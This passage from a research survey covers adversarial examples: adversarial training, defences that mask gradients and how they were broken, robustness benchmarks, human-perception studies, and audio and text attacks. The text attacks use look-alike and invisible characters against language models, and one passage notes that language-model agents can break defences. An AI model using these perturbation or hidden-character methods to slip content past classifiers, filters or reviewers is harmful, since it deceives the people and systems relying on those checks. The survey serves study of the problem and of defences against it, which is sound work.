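The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make even the worst loss small. In practice, the training program runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. It repeats the attack for every batch because earlier perturbations may not fool the model after its weights change.

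Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory, the gradient with respect to the weights, computed at the current worst perturbation, still gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

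For CIFAR-10, adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps per image, so each weight update needed seven extra gradient computations. The resulting network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under 20 steps. Perturbations transferred from other networks were less effective. Accuracy was 64.2% on images perturbed for a separately trained copy and 86.0% on images perturbed for a copy with ordinary training.

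The method did much better on handwritten digits, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell sharply when the budget was slightly larger than the one used in training. Small networks that could learn the digits with normal training failed under adversarial training and gave the same answer for every image.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared at about the same time, and some had much better reported results. Defensive distillation was among the most prominent and reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains one network, then trains a second of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During both stages, the program divides the class scores by a constant, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities, but it skips this division after training.

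Carlini and Wagner found that this mainly made the attacks' gradient calculations fail. The second network learns to give scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division. Without the division, the probability of the winning class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient of the usual loss has no direction to move in. Their own attack uses the scores instead of the probabilities. It succeeded on every image, with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed for an undefended network.

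In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. Biggio and colleagues encountered this by accident in 2013, when their neural networks' scores changed too little with the input to guide their attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on one of three forms of gradient masking, and there was a technique for attacking each form.

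Some defences first clean the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as a denoising program. The attacker can run this step normally when computing the model's output but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This works because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the approximate gradient still points in roughly the right direction. Other defences change the image or the network at random each time, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long optimization process before classifying it, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow extremely large as it is computed back through the process. The attacker can avoid this by restricting the search to images that the process would leave unchanged.

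Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to reduce the accuracy of four of the seven defences to 0%, and that of two others to 5% and 9%, within the budgets the defenders had chosen. The seventh still had an accuracy of 55%. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model still had an accuracy of 47% under attack, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

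Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients. An attack that takes many steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single step, and an attacker with the model's weights should succeed at least as often as one without them. If the perturbation can be any size, any attack should reach 100% success, because the attacker can replace the image entirely. If a test gives a different result, the attack is failing for technical reasons, and its failure is little evidence that the model is robust.

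Carlini and colleagues conclude that a defence should be tested by an adaptive attacker, someone who knows how it works and designs an attack against it. They compare this with cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything except the key. But many researchers who followed this advice still overestimated their defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose creators had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion may not last, because Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that a 2025 test found that agents built on language models could break up to 75% of simplified practice defences, though no more than 21% of real ones.

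### Where defences stand

Automated attacks can set a common minimum standard. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest perturbation. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so masking the gradient does not stop it. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

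*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, a comparison that papers on robustness seldom make. The table lists the most robust model for each test.

| Test and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
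| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), max norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The first row is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, especially because AutoAttack is a harder test. An ordinary model would score almost zero in that column. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of only about three steps of 255 to make their CIFAR-10 network output a randomly chosen target label, well within a budget of eight.

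Robust models also make many more mistakes on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes almost 13 times as many as the best ordinary model, and the most robust ImageNet model makes more than twice as many. Adversarial training does not account for all of the difference, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap in accuracy shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet.

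All four models in the table combine adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique by Sajjad Amini and colleagues that needs no further training. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse sets it to that average, which leaves an attacker fewer small variations to exploit. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

Closing the gap by scaling up would take a great deal of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic training images. Their best model reached 74% under AutoAttack, and they predicted that further growth would be slow and level off near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would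 level off at about the same point, because some of the images no longer match their labels. On this estimate, a perfect score is impossible at a budget of 8/255, and the best RobustBench model has about 15 points left to gain instead of 25.

These scores also hold only for the kinds of attack tested. Talluri describes a 2023 comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. Even within the standard budget, AutoAttack can miss errors. One later attack found more errors in 16 of 20 defended models. In 2025, researchers found gradient masking under certain settings in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training.

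Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, so their guarantees do not depend on any particular attack. The leading method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this size is typically smaller than that of perturbations people fail to notice, and that the method takes a lot of computation. The paper concludes that no current defence offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, proof and practical robustness.

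In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day". Two of the four co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have broken many of the defences against such perturbations. The paper is mainly about language models, where attackers are not limited to small changes and nobody has defined exactly what counts as a successful attack. It argues that if researchers could not solve the simple, well-defined problem in ten years, there is little hope for the harder one.

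The paper also sets out opposing views. One is that small perturbations were only ever a simplified stand-in for real attacks, so moving on to harder problems is a sign of maturity rather than failure. Another is that newer language models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but the worst case has barely improved. For image classifiers, the CIFAR-10 figures show real progress in the worst case too, at least under AutoAttack. The same figures also justify calling the problem "unsolved", since an attacker can still defeat the best model on RobustBench for about a quarter of the images, even though the images are tiny and have only ten possible labels.

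## What "imperceptible" means and how it is tested

Attack budgets rest on the assumption that a small enough perturbation makes no difference to people. Researchers usually call such a perturbation imperceptible, but they use the word for three separate claims.

Calling a change to an image "imperceptible" can mean one of three things. The strictest is that the original and altered images are indistinguishable, so a viewer who sees them side by side cannot tell them apart. A weaker claim is that the change is inconspicuous, so someone who sees only the altered image notices nothing odd. The weakest is that the change is label-preserving, so people still give the image the same label, whatever else they notice. Film grain on a photograph of a dog is label-preserving and, to most viewers, inconspicuous, but anyone who has the clean photograph can tell the two apart.

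*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the study tested only whether the perturbation was label-preserving. The attack fooled a digit classifier by setting an average of 32 of an image's 784 pixels to full intensity. The researchers showed original and altered digits to 349 people, who said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, people named the right digit about 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Nobody asked the participants whether they noticed the stray bright pixels, which are easy to see on a plain background.

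Which claim matters depends on who looks at the image and what they can compare it with.

| Use | Who looks | What the perturbation has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring robust accuracy | Usually nobody | Label-preserving, or the "correct" answer is no longer correct |
| Getting a picture past a filter and a human reviewer | The reviewer, who sees only the altered picture | Inconspicuous |
| Cloaking a portrait or an artwork | The public, who see only the published version, and the owner, who has both | Inconspicuous to the public, and ideally indistinguishable to the owner |
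| Making a dataset useless for training | People who use the data legitimately, and collectors who may inspect it | Label-preserving, and inconspicuous if collectors would try to remove it |
| Poisoning a model with correctly labelled images | Anyone who checks the training data | Inconspicuous and label-preserving |

Justin Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), argue that anyone who studies a rule for attackers as a security question should give at least one realistic situation where it applies. A rule that allows only small changes to an image often fails this test. Someone uploading a banned picture can crop it, tint it or write across it, and the reviewer usually has no original to compare it with. Cloaking fits the rule better, since the owner of a portrait or painting has a reason to keep it looking the same.

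### Norms as stand-ins for perception

A norm is a cheap substitute for asking people. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with each of its 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by 8/255, the max norm is 8/255, or about 0.0314, and the L2 norm is

0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of about 1.74. The standard L2 budget for such images is 0.5, less than a third of that. Spread evenly, this budget allows each value to change by about 2.3 steps of 255. It also allows one value to change by half its range if the other 3,071 stay the same, which a max-norm budget of 8/255 forbids. For the same change to every value, the L2 norm grows with image size. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of about 12.2.

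Neither norm is a good measure of how noticeable movement is. Suppose the left half of the small image is black and the right half is white. A viewer without the original would not notice if the picture shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black or the reverse, so 96 values change by 1. The L2 norm of this change is 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 above, and the max norm is 1, the highest possible.

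An image of a different object can also be closer to the original, as measured by a norm, than a noisy copy is. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2 norm. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.3, a common budget for these digits, gives an L2 distance of 8.4, yet people can still read it. In the max norm, the noisy copy is closer to the 7, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow considers norms convenient, and some of them better than others for keeping the label intact.

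The original argument for the max norm was an analogy with measuring devices, which don't register changes smaller than their precision. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because how many pixels change matters to people as well as the size of the largest change. In 2018, Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter argued more generally that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The shifted picture shows that it is not necessary, and the 7 and the 9 show that a small L2 distance is not sufficient.

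### Measures closer to human judgement

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a method that searches for a perturbation using human judgements of similarity instead of a norm, and reports that a few rounds are enough. The method is still far too slow for perturbing thousands of images.

LPIPS ("learned perceptual image patch similarity"), which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, takes fewer resources. A program feeds both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal values at several layers, position by position. It weights and squares the differences, averages them over each layer and adds up the averages. A score of 0 means the network responds to both images in the same way. To set the weights, the researchers showed people a small piece of an image with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. LPIPS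 matches such choices better than pixel distance does, and the cloaking tool Glaze uses it to limit how much it changes an image.

LPIPS is based on people's comparisons of images with an original, so a low score is better evidence that a picture resembles its original than that it looks natural when seen alone. No single score marks the point at which people start to notice a change. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so it has adversarial examples too. An optimizer that only has to keep LPIPS low may find a change that barely raises the score but that people see at once.

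Some attacks exploit the fact that people overlook changes more easily in busy parts of a picture than in plain areas such as a clear sky. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes one such attack, which concentrates the perturbation in busy areas, and compares it with a standard attack in a study of 35 people. The attack was developed because visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on robust networks. Better defences can therefore make attacks easier to see, even if they do not stop them.

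### How often people notice

Several studies have tested visibility on human viewers, using different tasks. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and rated each pair from 1 (no perceptible difference) to 3 (an annoying difference). Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge bird photographs one at a time as perturbed or not. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) measured how often people detected perturbations on faces. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed by a new attack, into clean and perturbed.

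| Study | Largest change of 8 steps out of 255 | Largest change of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (side by side) | Mean rating below 2 | Mean rating above 2.5 |
| Redgrave and Czajka (single images) | Over 80% detected | Not tested |
| *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* | – | About 60% for two attacks, where guessing gives 50% |
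| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (single images) | 27.4% detected | 42% detected |

At the usual budget of 8/255, people detected over 80% of the perturbed images in one study and about a quarter in another. Differences in study design may explain part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants a strongly perturbed example first, and each participant saw the same photograph clean and at four perturbation strengths, so they could compare versions from memory. Participants still rarely detected the weakest perturbations, and they detected a majority only at 4/255 and above. In the side-by-side study, a rating of 2 meant a difference that people could see but did not mind, so a mean rating below 2 does not show that the pairs were indistinguishable.

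Within the same budget, the visibility of a perturbation also depends on the method of attack. In a second test for *Pushing the Frontier*, 10 participants each saw 40 images. Every image was perturbed at 16/255 by one of four methods, and participants picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these percentages show relative visibility and are not detection rates.

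Researchers who need an undetectable change can measure the detection threshold for the images they are using. The brain-imaging study *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) did this with a pilot test in which people tried to tell images apart, and limited most of its analysis to perturbations below that threshold.

### Whether the perturbations affect people

Noticing a perturbation is different from being misled by it. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that people have proper adversarial examples, a view they call the "crocodile conjecture". If people did have them, a small change to any picture, such as a photograph of bananas, could make a person see a crocodile or anything else the attacker chose.

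Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, were the first to test thoroughly whether adversarial examples also fool people. They point out that adversarial examples are not imperceptible by definition. If they were, none could exist for people, because changing what a person takes an image to be changes what that person perceives. They therefore used visible perturbations, which changed pixel values by up to 32 on a 255-step scale. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Each of 38 participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

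A drop in accuracy could simply mean that the perturbation had degraded the image. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its match with the image. The flipped version changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Participants also made more errors with the unflipped version, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points according to a later analysis of the data. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance.

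With no time limit, the perturbations generally did not change the label people gave. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog test without a limit and still found slightly more errors with the proper perturbation, 13.5% compared with 8.9%. They acknowledge that some of the original effect may have occurred because the perturbations covered parts of the picture that people needed.

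In their main experiments, participants saw two slightly altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if neither showed one. In the most telling experiment, with 389 people, one version of an omelette picture might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some trials asked about "cat" and others about "truck", so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the results. Across perturbation budgets from 2 to 16 steps out of 255, people favoured the version predicted by the networks, and the effect grew with the budget. At 2 steps, people chose that version on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, while a network not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

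This effect is real but very small, and the forced comparison was designed to reveal it. When participants labelled single images, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps, so the perturbations still preserved the label despite slightly influencing people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. In a further experiment, people preferred perturbations from networks whose changes followed the edges of objects more closely. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also reports that averaging the perturbations many networks produce for one image reveals features people can recognise, including the object's outline.

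### When the label does change

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect on their answers, while those from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of them. When a perturbation was designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

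Gaziv and colleagues call an L2 norm of 30 a low budget because random changes of the same size do not affect people's answers. But their images have 150,528 values, so a norm of 30 typically changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255, about two and a half times as much as a change of 8/255 everywhere. The perturbations also introduce recognisable features of the new animal. One can object that a picture of a dog with enough bird-like detail added is partly a picture of a bird, and that a person who answers "bird" is not mistaken. The crocodile conjecture therefore survives at the budgets most attacks use, but whether it survives at 30 depends on what counts as small.

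The result implies that robustness tests can't rely on people's tolerance of random noise to show that a perturbation budget preserves labels, because a perturbation that changes people's answers can have the same norm as noise they ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with people suggested that even a budget of 8/255 changes some labels on CIFAR-10's tiny images.

### Guessing the machine's answer

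Other research has tested whether people can see why a network made its mistake. In the eight experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked most participants to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look like no particular object but that a network labels with confidence. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance. People also did better than chance on the altered digits from Papernot and colleagues, when asked which digit the machine had mistaken each one for.

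Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The figure of 88% includes people who matched the network on as few as two of 48 images. By the same method, 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with it. On average, people matched the network on 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and on 16% of the digits, compared with 11% for guessing.

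In new experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, agreement fell to 28.5% (chance was 25%) when the wrong labels shared obvious features with the picture, such as an orange curve that might be a volcano or a table lamp. For static-like images they generated themselves, agreement was no better than chance. People seem to have made educated guesses from colours and shapes, at least for most of the pictures.

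Zhou and Firestone's results undermine the idea that a network's errors are always meaningless to people when the pattern behind them is visible. The results do not directly concern faint perturbations, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even when forced to choose.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues found a limit to how far adversarial training brings networks closer to people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels, with no time limit. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the four models used to make the pictures predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

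The average had to be 50%, because whenever two models give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. One of the four models could still have done much better than the rest, but none did. Seventeen robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These results do not contradict those of Gaziv and colleagues, because the pictures are not small changes to photographs. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only close to its training images, and further away its categories can still differ from people's. A robust model is therefore a poor substitute for human participants in judging whether a change is label-preserving.

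### Sound

In audio, the perturbation is a second sound added to the recording. Limiting its volume works about as badly as limiting a norm does for pictures, because people hear a faint hiss in silence but not under a drumbeat. Hearing researchers use the term masking for this effect, in which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to store some parts of a recording less precisely.

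In 2019, Yao Qin and colleagues used masking to attack a speech recognition system. Their program divides the original recording into short windows and calculates, for each window and frequency, how loud an added sound could be before a listener would hear it. The search for a perturbation then has two stages. The first finds a fairly quiet perturbation that makes the system transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. The second keeps that transcription while minimizing

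loss(x + δ, t) + α · average of max(0, power of δ − masking threshold),

where t is the chosen sentence, the average runs over frequencies and windows, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Sound below the threshold costs nothing, so the perturbation can be strong where the recording is loud and must nearly vanish where it is quiet. The attack produced the chosen sentence every time, and listening tests with people supported the claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Playing the result through a loudspeaker is harder, because echoes and background noise change both the perturbation and the sounds that hide it. Qin and colleagues made versions that survived simulated rooms.

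### Text

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel's value by 1/255. The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and a reader can usually see it. Replacing words with synonyms, as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer did, may leave a message inconspicuous and its meaning intact, but a reader comparing the two versions can tell them apart.

An attacker can get round this because people read shapes on a screen while a language model receives code numbers. Computers store the Latin letter "a" as 97 and a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as 1072. *Bad Characters*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues, describes four ways to exploit the difference. An attacker can replace letters with look-alikes or insert characters that have no width. Control characters for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts can make text appear in a different order from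 how it is stored, and deletion characters can remove a letter from view but not from the file.

Because text can't be changed in small numerical steps, Boucher and colleagues tried different edits and kept those that worsened the model's output most. One edit could significantly degrade the output, and three were enough to break most of the models they tested, including commercial systems from Google and Microsoft.

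Such text can meet the strictest standard, since a version with zero-width characters may be identical on screen to the original, pixel for pixel. It is also easier to repair than a perturbed photograph, because a program can delete the invisible characters and replace look-alikes with standard letters before the text reaches the model. The repair needs some care, because Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, and Arabic and Hebrew texts sometimes need the direction controls.

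## Why small changes have large effects and carry over to other models

An attack can change a network's answer while changing each pixel value by at most 1 or 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This is partly because the effects of many small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued when they introduced the fast gradient sign method.

### Many small changes add up

Consider a linear classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each a list of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, but some are positive and others negative. An attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

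150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, so the score moves by only about

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both perturbations are the same size under the max norm and the L2 norm, but the aligned one has 388 times the effect. If the score is one class's lead over another, a shift of 5.9 can change the model's answer even when it had assigned the right class 350 times the probability of the wrong one. A shift of 0.015 changes that ratio by about 1.5%.

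This explains why random noise is nearly harmless and why training on it is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two kinds of random noise. The classifiers' error rates on perturbed digits were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a classifier trained without noise.

The argument also implies that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily further in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, the wrong answers continued over a long, unbroken range. This result conflicts with Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with the rational numbers, in which adversarial examples occur only at very precise locations. The later discovery of universal perturbations is consistent with the result, since one direction can work for many images.

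Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in a similar way. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. To test this, they perturbed images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to two simpler classifiers, a linear one and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to points it has learned. When both the deep network and the simpler classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time for the linear classifier and 54.3% of the time for the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that models share.

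The addition argument is only a partial explanation. It applies to any model with many inputs and weights of this size, whatever the weights respond to. But adversarial training produces networks with just as many inputs that resist much larger perturbations, so having many inputs does not by itself make a deep network fragile. A full explanation must also cover why ordinary training makes networks so sensitive to certain directions, and why separately trained networks are sensitive to the same ones.

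### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these directions correspond to real patterns in the data. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack, both in the training data and in new photographs. A model trained only for accuracy will tend to use the texture, even if people can't see it. An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a dog with a very small change.

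Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a non-robust feature. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the correct class. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the corresponding measure under attack:

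average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse its connection with the label within the budget.

The main evidence is an experiment with images that seem to have the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then used it to perturb every training image towards the next class in the list, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and relabelled each image as that class. A picture of a cat still looked like a cat, but it was perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed ones.

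A person who learned from this dataset would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The new classifier labeled 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the visible content of the training images always pointed to the wrong class, the classifier must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs. Perturbations that only exploited quirks of the first network would not have helped the second classify clean images.

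The online journal Distill published comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies from its authors. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined a second version of the experiment, in which each image's target class was random, so its visible content was unrelated to the new label before the attack. A perturbation towards "deer" might then add a faint trace of ordinary, visible deer features, and the new classifier could learn from those. Goh found that this could account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version with the next class in the list rules this out, because the visible features consistently point to the wrong label and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

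Eric Wallace questioned whether perturbations were needed. He showed that a new model can also learn from unperturbed images paired with an earlier model's wrong labels. If the earlier model tends to label green pictures "frog", the new model can still learn from its errors that green goes with frogs, which is often right. On this view, the experiment is a case of distillation, in which one model copies another. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this fits their claim, because a copy can only do well on real photographs if what it copies is useful there.

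They also described evidence that a network's vulnerability depends partly on its training data. Ilyas and colleagues had built a modified version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly robust features. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, were fairly robust on the original images. The standard design and training method therefore do not make a network vulnerable on every dataset.

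### Examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted that ordinary attacks use real features, but showed that an attacker can avoid them. Besides the target network, he trained ten others of the same design from different random starting points. His attack minimizes

loss(target network, x + δ, wrong label) + average of loss(other networks, x + δ, correct label)

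so it looks for a change that fools one network and leaves the others right. He then tested the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack.

| Attack and budget | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | New classifier trained on the examples: correct on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
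| Projected gradient descent, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last column repeats the mislabelling experiment. With Nakkiran's examples, the new classifier learned what a person would have learned and labelled about three quarters of the test images as the next class. His attack therefore found flaws specific to a single network, within the same budgets. The examples that did not transfer also taught a new classifier nothing about real images. Engstrom and colleagues took this as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features.

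Nakkiran's figures also qualify their claim that classifiers trained on the mislabelled dataset followed the faint features more than the visible ones. In his version at 8/255, 40.4% of the new classifier's answers matched the visible content of the training images and only 23.7% matched the faint features. Under the L2 budget of 2.5, 27.3% matched the visible content and 33.2% matched the faint features. Which features a classifier follows more seems to depend on the details of the attack.

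Nakkiran also built a dataset without any fragile patterns. Its images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorized the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust, so the cause here was overfitting.

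Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such bugs exist. They claimed that fixing the bugs will not remove all adversarial examples, because accurate models also rely on patterns people do not see. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim, but they show that the original title was too strong if it refers to all adversarial examples.

Two later papers refine the division. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing features of the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. A network may respond to a small pattern that is part of something recognizable but looks meaningless by itself, like a patch of fur cut out of a picture. So a perturbation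 can look like noise and still be related to the visible object.

### Distance to the boundary

Geometric explanations start from the distance between an image and the nearest boundary between two classes. In a space with many dimensions, the boundary can be far away in almost every direction and very close in a few. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this for convolutional networks. These networks, the standard image classifiers before transformers, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

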